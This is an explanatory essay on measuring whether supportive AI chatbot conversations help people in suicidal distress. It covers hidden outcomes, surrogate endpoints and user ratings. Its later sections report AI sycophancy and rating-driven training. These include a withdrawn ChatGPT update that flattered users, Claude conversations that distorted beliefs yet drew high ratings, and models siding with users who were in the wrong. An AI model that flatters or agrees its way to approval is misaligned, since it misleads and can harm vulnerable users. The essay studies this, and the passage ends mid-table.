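# Measuring whether a supportive AI conversation helped when the outcome is hidden

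## What counts as help, and why the outcome is hidden

People in distress have long talked to friends, therapists and telephone crisis lines, and many now also talk to general-purpose AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites a survey in which three in ten US adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. Companies do not market general-purpose chatbots as health care, and regulators do not treat them as such. It is hard to find out whether these conversations help, because most of what matters happens after they end, where the company running the AI (the provider) cannot see it. Researchers and providers therefore measure other things, from user ratings to death records.

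An invented case shows the difficulty. Ana writes to a chatbot at 1:40 a.m. She has lost her job, her sister has stopped answering her messages, and she can no longer see the point of going on. The AI replies warmly, asks directly whether she is thinking of suicide, gives her the number of a crisis line, and talks with her for forty minutes about how to get through the night. Ana thanks it, says the conversation helped, and logs off.

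The provider now has the text and times of the messages. It may also have a rating, if Ana pressed a thumbs-up button, and an automatic flag. Anthropic, for example, uses a classifier, a small AI model that scans active conversations for signs of suicide risk and brings up a banner pointing to helplines. If Ana comes back next week under the same account, the provider will have a record of that visit too.

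The provider does not know whether Ana slept, rang the number, or meant her thanks. It also cannot be sure how to read the text, since users' intentions in such conversations are, in Anthropic's words, "often genuinely ambiguous", and a message about suicide may come from a novelist or a researcher. If Ana never returns, the provider's records look the same whether she recovered, switched to another company's chatbot, or died.

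### Seven things "helped" can mean

When Ana said the conversation helped, she could have meant several things, and so could a provider that claims its product helps people. The table lists the main possible meanings in chronological order.

| What "helped" might mean | When it would show | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana feels some relief | During the conversation | Ana; the provider in part, through what she writes |
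| She gets through the night safely | By morning | Ana, anyone she lives with |
| She and her sister are speaking again | Days to weeks | Ana, her sister |
| She begins treatment | Weeks to months | Ana, her doctor or therapist |
| She has fewer symptoms of depression | About three months | Ana, a clinician who asks |
| She makes no suicide attempt | Months to years | Ana, sometimes family or a hospital |
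| She does not die by suicide | Years | Family, the authorities who register deaths |

The top row is a proximal outcome, meaning the person's state during or at the end of the conversation. The rows below it are increasingly distal outcomes, which happen days, months or years later. People care most about the outcomes at the bottom of the table, where providers see less than they do at the top.

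Which row should count depends partly on what one thinks the AI is for. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, describe Question, Persuade, Refer, a method that trains members of the public as "gatekeepers" who ask about suicidal thoughts, persuade the person to accept help and point them to it. One participant in their consultations wondered whether chatbots might act as gatekeepers. On this view the forty minutes of comfort are secondary, and the conversation succeeded if Ana reached a trained human being. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, similarly argues in NPR's report that someone who intends to die needs a person trained in assessing suicide risk. But Saltz and Leibowicz also warn that an AI that breaks off the conversation can in effect abandon someone in crisis, which may itself be a harm. An AI that gave Ana a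 phone number and then stopped replying would do well on referral but badly on relief.

The rows can also conflict. A conversation that soothes Ana at two in the morning might make it easier for her to say nothing to her sister or her doctor the next day, or it might equally calm her enough to call one of them. We can't tell which will happen by measuring her relief at the end of the chat.

### Delay

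Clinicians usually think about suicide risk over months and years. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that of every hundred people at high risk only three or four would die by suicide "over the next couple years". Risk also rises and falls, sometimes within a single conversation, so Ana's calm at half past two is weak evidence about her risk the following week, let alone the following year.

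Waiting longer makes it very hard to say what one night's conversation contributed. Over two years, Ana may find work, start medication, quarrel again with her sister and have two hundred more conversations with the same chatbot.

Models also change while a provider waits for outcomes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described how an updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, handled users in distress. Eleven months later, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), a summary of its developer conference, presented GPT-6 Astra. A provider that waits two years to find out whether conversations helped gets results for a model that most of its users no longer use.

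### Rarity

Litman's figure has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to judge conversations by deaths. If three or four in a hundred die, a provider that declared every conversation with a high-risk user a success would be right about survival 96 or 97 times in a hundred, whatever the AI had said. That Ana is alive in two years' time is therefore almost no evidence that the conversation was a good one. Comparing small groups does not help much. Four deaths among a hundred users of one model and three among a hundred users of another is a difference that chance produces all the time. (Litman was speaking of people at high risk. The users whom a classifier flags are a more mixed group, and their rate is probably lower.)

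In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of its weekly active users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* puts this at 1.2 million people a week, based on more than 800 million weekly users.

Even this count is uncertain because the base rate, meaning how often something occurs in a group over a stated period, is so low. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a rare disease, where an accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones. As an invented example, suppose 150 of 100,000 users (0.15%) are true cases, and a detector catches 135 of them but wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It then flags about 1,000 people by mistake, only about one flag in eight is correct, and the apparent rate is 1.1%, about seven times the true one. If the detector wrongly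 flags only 0.1%, it makes about 100 mistakes and the apparent rate falls to roughly 0.24%, almost a fivefold drop. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its figures may change materially as its definitions and methods develop.

The weekly figure also cannot simply be turned into a yearly one. The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people came back every week, to about 62 million, if they were different people each week, and OpenAI's estimate does not narrow that range.

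Newer counts of ChatGPT users have come without a newer estimate of the share who show signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, gave a total of more than 900 million weekly users. In August, NPR still used the old share of 0.15%, which gave 1.35 million people. In late September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the weekly total at 1.2 billion, according to Rocha's *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* (2026). At the old share that would be 1.8 million people a week, but this assumes that the about 400 million people who have joined since the share was estimated are as likely to show such signs as earlier users.

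These numbers count people who bring suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, but they don't measure its effect on them. Many of those people would have had such thoughts anyway. According to a figure cited by Platformer, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 seriously considered suicide in 2024. Platformer hoped that OpenAI would later publish data showing whether its changes to the model had made the harms less common. But a fall in the share of users who express suicidal thoughts could mean that fewer users were in despair, that fewer were willing to tell the chatbot, or that OpenAI had adjusted its detector. OpenAI also publishes scores for the quality of its models' replies, but these scores don't measure what happened to the people who read them.

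### Unobservability

Delay and rarity would matter less if the provider eventually learned the outcome. It usually doesn't, because nothing in the product's normal operation reports what happens in Ana's life outside the chat.

Features that connect users to other people may not reveal the outcome either. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name a friend or relative as a contact. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm and trained reviewers agree, the company sends the contact a short message suggesting that they check in. The message leaves out the content of the chat to protect the user's privacy. Sending it may well be a good idea, but OpenAI describes no step in which the contact reports back, so the company might never learn whether they checked in.

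NPR reported the case of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at age 29. Her parents, her closest friend and her therapist had not known how serious things were. Months later, the friend asked to look at her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, in which Sophie had described what she was going through. The chatbot had recommended 988, the US crisis line, but it remains unclear whether she contacted it.

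The people around her could not see the conversations, which on their own did not show how her life was going. The connection came to light only because a friend opened a laptop and her grieving family chose to speak publicly. Cases that surface this way are a poor sample because they over-represent deaths, and among those, deaths where somebody found the chat log. They leave out people who talked to a chatbot, felt better and went to see a doctor, because those people leave nothing for a journalist to find.

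### The missing counterfactual

Even if all of this went away and the provider received a truthful report on every user for two years, it would still not know whether its conversations had helped. It would also need to know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person without the conversation or with a different one. Nobody can observe this for any individual, because Ana cannot both have the conversation and not have it.

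Imagine 1,000 people like Ana, of whom 990 go through the following month without a suicide attempt. The provider sees that number, but not how many would have done so without the AI. If 980 would have, the AI prevented ten attempts on balance, and if 995 would have, it added five.

Public arguments about chatbots and suicide are often about counterfactuals. Laura Reiley, Sophie Rottenberg's mother, believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. She may be right, but her claim depends on what her daughter would have done without the chatbot, and the 1,800 pages cannot settle that because they only record what happened with it. The same problem applies to a user who writes that an AI saved their life. That user is probably the best source on how they felt, but has to guess what would have happened that night without the AI.

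Whether a conversation helped also depends on what it is compared with. Ana's conversation might be better than lying awake alone but worse than a talk with her sister, who didn't pick up the phone. A provider choosing between two versions of its model needs to compare those versions with each other. A health service deciding whether to recommend chatbots needs to know what people would do without them, which for some is nothing.

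### Regression to the mean

Using a person's state before the conversation as a substitute for the counterfactual tends to overstate how much the conversation helped. People tend to look for help when they are at their worst, and someone measured at an extreme moment will tend to be nearer their usual state at the next measurement, whatever anyone did in between. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

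Suppose Ana's distress over ten evenings, on a scale from 0 to 10, is 4, 5, 3, 6, 4, 9, 5, 4, 6 and 4, an average of 5. She writes to the chatbot on the sixth evening, when she is at 9, and the next evening she is at 5. Suppose also that the conversation had no effect, and she just had a terrible evening followed by an ordinary one. A before-and-after comparison would still show an improvement of four points. If the conversation had instead harmed her, leaving her one point worse the next day than she would otherwise have been, she would score 6, and the comparison would still show an improvement of three points.

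For a group, a simple formula gives the size of the effect. Let *m* be the average score of the population, *x* the score at which people seek help, and *r* the correlation between scores on the two occasions (1 if everyone keeps their place exactly, 0 if today's score tells one nothing about tomorrow's). If scores are equally spread out on both occasions and the relation between them is a straight line, then with no help of any kind:

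expected next score = *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*)

If the average distress score is 4, the correlation between successive scores is 0.5, and people write in at 9, their expected next score is 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5. That is an improvement of 2.5 points even if the conversation did nothing. If distress is steadier, with a correlation of 0.8, the expected score is 8 and the improvement is only one point. Crediting the conversation with this improvement is therefore a larger error for people in a sudden crisis than for those with a long, unchanging depression. The expected improvement also doesn't imply recovery, since a person whose usual state is bad returns to a bad state.

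### Crisis lines and the same problem

Crisis lines faced these difficulties long before chatbots did. People in acute distress can call a crisis line, or in many places text or message it online, to talk with a trained volunteer or counsellor. Samaritans runs one in Britain, and the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline has operated in the United States since 2022. The person answering listens, tries to judge how much danger the caller is in, and helps them plan the next hours or find further care. If the danger seems immediate, some lines call the emergency services.

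That last step is one reason anonymity matters so much. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will, and that sending the police can put members of some minority groups at risk of violence. A line that lets people withhold their names will get calls from people who would otherwise have stayed away. But when the caller hangs up, the counsellor often has no name and no agreed way of getting in touch, and may be unable to tell whether the next day's caller is the same person. Researchers can measure suicide rates after a call only where they can link callers to death registers, which requires some means of identifying them.

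An AI provider often has a user account, a complete transcript and a record of earlier visits, where a crisis line may have only a counsellor's notes. But the provider's records cover only what the person typed, so it knows roughly as much as the crisis line about how the person was doing the next morning. Both also hear from people at a moment when their next measurement would probably look better even without help.

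## When an early measure can stand in for a later outcome

A provider that cannot see what happens to Ana over the next two years can still record something before she logs off, such as a rating or a fall in her distress. A measure that researchers use in place of an outcome they cannot observe in time is called a proxy. Researchers usually justify a proxy by a correlation, meaning that people who score well on it tend to fare better later. A surrogate endpoint is a proxy that meets a higher standard, because researchers have shown that it predicts an intervention's effect on the final outcome. When a new drug or a new model improves a surrogate endpoint, one can expect the outcome to improve too. Cardiologists found in 1989 that a proxy can correlate well with an outcome and still fall far short of this standard.

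### The heart-drug trial

Heart attack survivors with many skipped beats (beats out of step with the regular rhythm) are unusually likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that stopped the skipped beats, and they reasoned that the drugs must also prevent sudden deaths. They wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions on that basis, as Mike Lauer recalls in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). Many thought it would be unethical to run a trial that gave some patients a placebo.

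The doubters still got their trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began enrolling patients in June 1987. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, the investigators first tried the drugs on patients openly and then randomised only those who responded. Treatment had therefore already succeeded on the proxy in every randomised patient before the comparison began.

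In April 1989 the investigators stopped testing two of the three drugs because too many of the patients taking them had died. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on those two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The investigators stopped testing the third drug in 1991, also because of excess deaths.

People with skipped beats were at higher risk, but removing the skipped beats with these drugs did not make those people safer, and the investigators could not explain the extra deaths. Lauer notes that the same reasoning sometimes works, since many drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol also prevent strokes and heart attacks. Before the trial, however, skipped beats had also seemed to be a convincing early measure.

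### Prentice's criterion

The biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test in the same year. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, reserved the word "surrogate" for a measure with a particular property: a valid test of whether the treatments differ on that measure is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. To make this checkable, Prentice required that once we know the proxy, the outcome no longer depends on the treatment. Writing *W* for the treatment, *S* for the proxy and *Y* for the outcome, a simple version is:

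P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

The left side is the probability of the outcome for people with a given proxy score and treatment. The right side is the probability for people with that proxy score, regardless of treatment. Prentice's version uses death or disease rates at each moment of follow-up, given the proxy's history up to then. The proxy must also carry some information about the outcome, P(*Y* | *S*) ≠ P(*Y*), since otherwise a treatment could change the proxy without changing the outcome.

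Suppose a provider compares an old model with a new one and uses thumbs-up ratings as its proxy. The criterion requires that people who pressed thumbs-up face the same later risk whichever model they talked to. The same must hold among people who did not press it.

Prentice's criterion for letting an early measure stand in for a later outcome is hard to meet. Prentice discussed a project to evaluate breast cancer screening by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. For the criterion to hold, the definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that cancers outside it carry hardly any risk of death, and narrow enough that women inside it have the same prospects whether or not they were screened. Widening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

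The criterion also applies only to the treatments being compared. Prentice wrote that blood pressure may be a fair stand-in for heart disease when comparing two blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing two drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, satisfaction might be a reasonable proxy when comparing two wordings of the same advice, but a poor one when comparing a chatbot that talks with the user all night to one that hands the user over to a crisis counsellor.

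An early measure can correlate with a later outcome only because both have a common cause, and then it is a poor stand-in. Someone with a friend asleep in the next room may be both easier to comfort and safer, so comfort and safety will be correlated in the data. But a model that is better at comforting people doesn't give them a friend nearby, so it may not make them safer.

The treatment can also affect the outcome in ways the proxy doesn't capture. Prentice's example is a cancer treatment that shrinks the tumour but has life-threatening side effects. A chatbot could relieve Ana's distress but also keep her company until dawn, so that she doesn't call her sister as she otherwise would have.

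The proxy may also be too coarse to reveal a harm. Ana might press thumbs-up because she now has a plan to see her doctor, or because she has concluded that she needs no one but the chatbot, and the provider would receive the same data in either case.

### Two styles of conversation

Suppose a provider's chatbot can talk to people in distress in two styles, A and B, and the provider assigns users to one at random. A "bad outcome" is whatever the provider most wants to prevent over the following year. All the figures are invented.

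| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 60% | 90% |
| Bad outcomes among satisfied users | 5% | 9% |
| Bad outcomes among other users | 10% | 14% |
| Bad outcomes among all users | 7% | 9.5% |

The bottom row is an average weighted by the shares of satisfied and unsatisfied users: 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 7% for A, and 0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 14% = 9.5% for B. An analyst who studies either style alone will find that satisfied users are five percentage points less likely to have a bad outcome. But if the provider picks B because it satisfies more users, 25 more users per 1,000 will have a bad outcome than with A.

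If satisfied users' risk is five points lower than unsatisfied users', B's extra 30 points of satisfaction should lower its overall rate by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points. But at any given level of satisfaction, the risk is four points higher with B than with A, so B's rate ends up 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 points higher. Satisfaction fails Prentice's criterion here because a satisfied user's risk is 5% with A but 9% with B.

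Part of the four-point gap could come from a change in who is satisfied rather than from harm that B does to each user. Suppose a style C affects nobody's outcome but satisfies three-quarters of the users whom A leaves dissatisfied. Those users have a 10% risk, so the rate among satisfied users rises from 5% to 6.7%, while the overall rate stays at 7%. Comparing only satisfied users would make C look worse than A, even though C does no harm. Only the overall rates, 7% for A and 9.5% for B, show that B is worse than A, and a provider needs the final outcomes to calculate them.

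Chen, Geng and Jia named this kind of reversal the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007). They defined it as a case where a treatment improves the proxy, and improving the proxy improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. VanderWeele showed in 2013 that a positive association between proxy and outcome does not guarantee the direction of the treatment's effect on the outcome either (recounted in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, 2026).

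The paradox can occur even when the treatment works entirely through the proxy. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces Chen and colleagues' numerical example about the heart drugs. In the example, 30% of patients depend on a corrected heart rhythm, of whom 98% do well with it and none without it. The other 70% hardly need it, as 99% do well with it and 98% without. The drug raises the share of patients with a corrected rhythm from 2% to 99% among those who hardly need it, but lowers the share from 98% to 79% among those who depend on it.

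With the drug, the share of all patients with a corrected rhythm rises from 31% to 93%, but the share who do well falls by about five points. A researcher who didn't know about the two kinds of patient might multiply the drug's effect on rhythm (62 points) by the average effect of rhythm on the outcome (30 points) and predict a gain of 19 points. A chatbot could likewise soothe many people who would have been all right anyway and fail the few whose safety depended on the conversation.

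*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher proxy scores must go with better outcomes, the treatment must not lower the chance of scoring above any given level, and people with the same score must do at least as well with the treatment as without it. Styles A and B meet the first two conditions but not the third, which is the one a provider cannot check without seeing final outcomes under both styles.

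### Checking a proxy across many trials

A single trial that measures the final outcome can show that a proxy worked once. To find out whether it will work for the next treatment, statisticians look at how well it worked in many earlier trials. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) extended Prentice's proposals, and *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) treats validation as a problem of combining trials.

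This approach separates two questions. At the individual level, do people with better proxy scores have better outcomes? At the trial level, do treatments that improve the proxy more also improve the outcome more? To answer the trial-level question, one takes each past trial, estimates the treatment's effect on the proxy and its effect on the outcome, and fits a line through the resulting points:

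effect on outcome = *a* + *b* × effect on proxy + error

If the points lie close to the line, the proxy has a record of predicting effects. Suppose three earlier changes to a chatbot raised satisfaction by 5, 10 and 20 points and cut bad outcomes by about 0.25, 0.5 and 1 point. The line then predicts that raising satisfaction by 30 points will cut bad outcomes by 1.5 points. Style B, which increased bad outcomes by 2.5 points, would lie far off the line. Satisfaction passes the individual-level test within both styles, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem.

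Online platforms have more experience using early measures to predict later outcomes than anyone who runs crisis conversations, because they run thousands of experiments a year and care about results months away. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who mostly agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that conclusions from 14 days of Netflix data agreed with those from day 63 about 95% of the time. But the early data identified only 79% of the changes that were clear successes at day 63 by one count, and 65% by another.

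These results are only mildly reassuring for a provider worried about Ana. Netflix used early readings of a measure to predict later readings of the same measure, which is much easier than predicting a suicide attempt from a rating. The reversals the platforms did find are also worryingly relevant. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of its quality filters, such as the one against clickbait. After a month they were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

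The trial-level method has its own problems. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a line fitted to notification experiments may wrongly predict the effect of a change in ranking, and that teams tend to stop obviously bad experiments early, which leaves less evidence about how a proxy behaves when a change does harm. Chance can also create a false relationship. If one group happens to contain more people who are doing well, both its satisfaction and its later outcomes will look better, even if the treatment did nothing. Across many experiments with weak effects, these chance differences make the proxy and the outcome appear to move together. One remedy is to split each experiment at random into two halves, then estimate the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on the outcome from the other.

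### The surrogate index

Most organisations do not have enough long experiments to fit such a line. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine a short experiment with older, non-experimental records. The older records must contain the proxies *S*, the background characteristics *X* and the final outcome *Y*. The experiment needs only the treatment *W*, the proxies and the background characteristics.

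The first step is to use the older records to predict the outcome from everything known early on. This prediction is the surrogate index:

index(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

The next step is to calculate the index for each person in the experiment. If the experimenters assigned the treatment by a coin toss, the estimated long-term effect is a difference between two averages:

estimated effect = average index with the treatment − average index without it

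This equals the true average effect under three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that the treated and untreated people in the experiment are comparable after adjusting for *X*, which randomisation guarantees. Surrogacy, which is Prentice's criterion again, means that the outcome does not depend on the treatment, given *S* and *X*. Comparability means that the same proxies and characteristics predict the same outcome in the experiment as in the older records.

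Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of follow-up. In Riverside, the programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. An index based on six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data put the effect at 6.1 points, using data from three other places to predict the long-term outcome. With only one quarter of data, the estimate was 1.1 points. Averaging the effect over the first six quarters would have overstated the nine-year effect at 11.7 points, because the benefit later faded.

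The estimate depends heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the six-quarter data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. The index gives more precise estimates than the final outcome (in Riverside the standard error was 35% smaller), which is useful when outcomes are rare. But Sigerson and colleagues point out that the narrow error margins don't account for the possibility that the assumptions are false.

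With styles A and B, they are. Say there are 1,000 users of each style and the older records contain the same equal mix. Of the 1,500 satisfied users, 111 had a bad outcome, which is 7.4%. Of the other 500, 54 did, or 10.8%. The index therefore predicts:

Style A: 0.6 × 7.4% + 0.4 × 10.8% = 8.8%

Style B: 0.9 × 7.4% + 0.1 × 10.8% = 7.7%

It picks B, the style with more bad outcomes. Randomisation took care of unconfoundedness, and comparability holds because both datasets contain the same mix, so the assumption that broke is surrogacy. Athey and colleagues also derive a formula for the size of the resulting error:

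error = E[*gap*(*S*) × *ρ*(*S*) × (1 − *ρ*(*S*))] / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

Here *gap* is the difference between the styles at a given proxy score, *ρ* is the share of people with that score who got style B, and *p* is the share who got B overall. The gap is 4 points at every score, *ρ* is 0.6 for satisfied users and 0.2 for the rest, and *p* is 0.5. The formula gives 4 × (0.75 × 0.24 + 0.25 × 0.16) / 0.25 = 3.5 points, which is the difference between the predicted improvement of about 1 point and the actual worsening of 2.5 points.

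A real provider would probably be worse off, because it would have long-term records only for its old model. If those records came from style A alone, the index would predict 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% = 5.5% for B, making B look even better. The provider couldn't detect this error from its data. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions cannot be tested when no dataset contains the treatment, the proxies and the outcome together.

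Adding more proxies can help, because each may capture a route to the outcome that the others miss. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who counts clicks to predict purchases. This works for informative adverts but not for clickbait, which gets clicks without making anyone want the product. Also measuring time spent on the seller's website would reduce the error. A provider might similarly combine Ana's rating with whether she contacted anybody the next day, if it could find that out.

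### Training on the proxy

So far the provider has used its proxy only to choose between two finished styles. Developers also train models on proxies, for example by rewarding replies that users rate highly, and this is much more likely to weaken the link between proxy and outcome. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed, in the 1970s, that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control.

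Sigerson and colleagues give an example. Suppose that in past experiments, changes that brought more users back after seven days also brought more back after sixty. A team told to raise the seven-day figure could send every user a notification every seven days. The figure would go up, but the team could no longer use the past experiments to predict how many users would return after sixty days, because the users in those experiments came back for other reasons.

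A training process can find such a shortcut without anyone intending it. Suppose there are 100 possible styles, and 99 of them satisfy between 40% and 70% of users, spread evenly. Among those 99, the bad-outcome rate is half a percentage point lower for every ten-point increase in satisfaction. The hundredth is style B, which satisfies 90% of users and has a bad-outcome rate of 9.5%. Perhaps users like it because it agrees with whatever they say. Across all 100 styles, the correlation between satisfaction and bad outcomes is about −0.66, so satisfaction looks like a good guide to safety.

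A provider that picks one of the 100 styles at random has a 1% chance of choosing B. If it draws two at random and keeps the more satisfying one, the chance is 2%, and if it draws ten and keeps the most satisfying, the chance is 10%. If it compares all 100 this way, it always chooses B.

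## User satisfaction and ratings

The provider in the last example ended up with style B because it trusted thumbs-up ratings. Real companies use them too. Ratings cost little to collect, arrive within seconds, and come from the only person who knows how the conversation felt.

### How companies collect and use ratings

Chatbots commonly show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to each reply. When a Claude user presses one, Anthropic receives the conversation up to that point and keeps it longer than it keeps ordinary chats. Researchers more often survey people after the chat, asking how good the replies were or how much they trust the AI, typically on a scale from 1 to 7. Many surveys also include a question about whether the person would come back.

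Nobody has to press a thumb, and those who do may not be typical. They probably include too many people with a very good or very bad experience. This matters because the usual statistic, the share of thumbs that point up, depends on who bothers to press. If *s* is the share of users who are satisfied, *u* the chance that a satisfied user presses thumbs-up, and *d* the chance that a dissatisfied user presses thumbs-down, then:

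thumbs-up rate = *s* × *u* / [*s* × *u* + (1 − *s*) × *d*]

Suppose 60% of users are satisfied. If 2% of satisfied users press thumbs-up and 1% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, 75% of the ratings are positive. If those two response rates are swapped, 43% are positive. The provider sees only the final percentage, which excludes anyone like Ana, who closes the laptop and goes to bed without rating the conversation.

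Ratings also shape the models. After training a language model to predict text, developers adjust it so that people find its replies useful. They commonly collect human judgements of replies, train a second model (a preference model) to predict those judgements, and reward the chatbot for replies that the preference model scores highly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now also train on material generated from written principles, but that human feedback still has a central role. Most of this feedback records what people like at the time.

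In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily (sycophancy). The company later explained that it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal, and that this had weakened the signals that limited flattery. Before the release, a small group of users had tried the new version and liked it.

### Ratings given before the outcome is known

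Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations in which Claude might weaken a user's control over their own life, which they call disempowerment potential. They defined three kinds. The AI might distort the user's beliefs, for example by agreeing that neighbours are spying on them. The user might hand over a moral judgement, such as whether their partner is a bad person, or might hand over personal decisions and actions, for instance by sending messages exactly as the AI wrote them.

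Claude models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 to estimate how common this is. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe kind, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind.

The ratings came from a separate sample of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and this was true of all three kinds.

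The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. Some users had come to believe something false and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. Most of them still believed it, and their conversations also scored above the baseline. Others had sent a message the AI drafted and come back to say things like "it wasn't me". Those conversations scored well below the baseline, as did those in which users had made moral judgements that weren't really their own.

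Asking for a rating later helps only if the user has by then noticed that something went wrong. Suppose Ana asks an AI to write to her sister, and it produces a furious message that she loves. If she presses thumbs-up before sending it, the rating records her pleasure at having found the words. If she rates the conversation the next day, after her sister has blocked her number, she may well press thumbs-down. But if the AI has persuaded her that her sister never cared about her, she may see the blocked number as proof that the AI was right and press thumbs-up again.

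The low ratings partly result from how the classifier defined distorted action. It counted a case only if the user expressed regret and connected it to the AI, and people who blame the AI are likely to rate it badly. The high ratings from users who had adopted false beliefs are more informative, because the definition didn't require those users to be pleased. Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations and didn't follow anyone from a high rating to a low one, so the story of Ana changing her mind is an interpretation of their results.

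Regret is also too rare to noticeably change the average rating. Signs of distorted action appeared in 0.018% of the ordinary conversations. If that share of ratings changed from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, the overall thumbs-up rate would drop by 0.018 percentage points, which is too small to notice when the monthly rate in the rated sample ranged from 72.8% to 83.7%.

The flagged conversations' high ratings may also partly reflect when they took place. Both the thumbs-up rate and the share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the study, and the potential rose most after May 2025. The researchers compared the flagged conversations with a baseline that pools all the months. From June to October 2025, the average thumbs-up rate for all conversations was about 83%, so conversations drawn mostly from those months could exceed the pooled baseline of 79.8% by up to about three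 points even if users liked them no better than other conversations. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, which makes it less likely that the high ratings arise because people rate personal topics more generously than coding.

The study also can't show what users would have preferred, because each rating applied to a whole conversation and nobody rated an alternative reply that left more of the decision to the user. Disempowerment potential is also not the same as harm to someone in crisis. Sharma and colleagues think safety should come before empowerment when a user is in acute danger, and most people would want an AI to take charge by firmly telling Ana to ring a crisis line.

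To test how a preference model chooses between replies, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over, then used an ordinary preference model to select the highest-scoring ones. The share of disempowering replies among those selected changed little when the preference model had more replies to choose from. The preference model, which developers had trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, therefore didn't favour disempowering replies as strongly as the raw ratings would suggest, but it didn't reliably protect against them either.

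One of their examples also shows that the labels can be debatable. An exhausted user who hasn't eaten asks the AI to "just decide for me". One reply orders the user to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes. Another gives nearly the same advice but asks what sounds doable. The preference model scored the first reply at 0.838 and the second at −0.139. The researchers count the first as disempowering, but a tired and hungry person might reasonably want it.

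### Experiments with an AI that takes the user's side

Sharma and colleagues could only observe people who had ended up in different conversations. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to different replies, which makes it much easier to tell what effect the replies had.

Across 11 leading models, the AI endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. The models also responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

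Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of the supportive version compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

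| | Imagined conflict, style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
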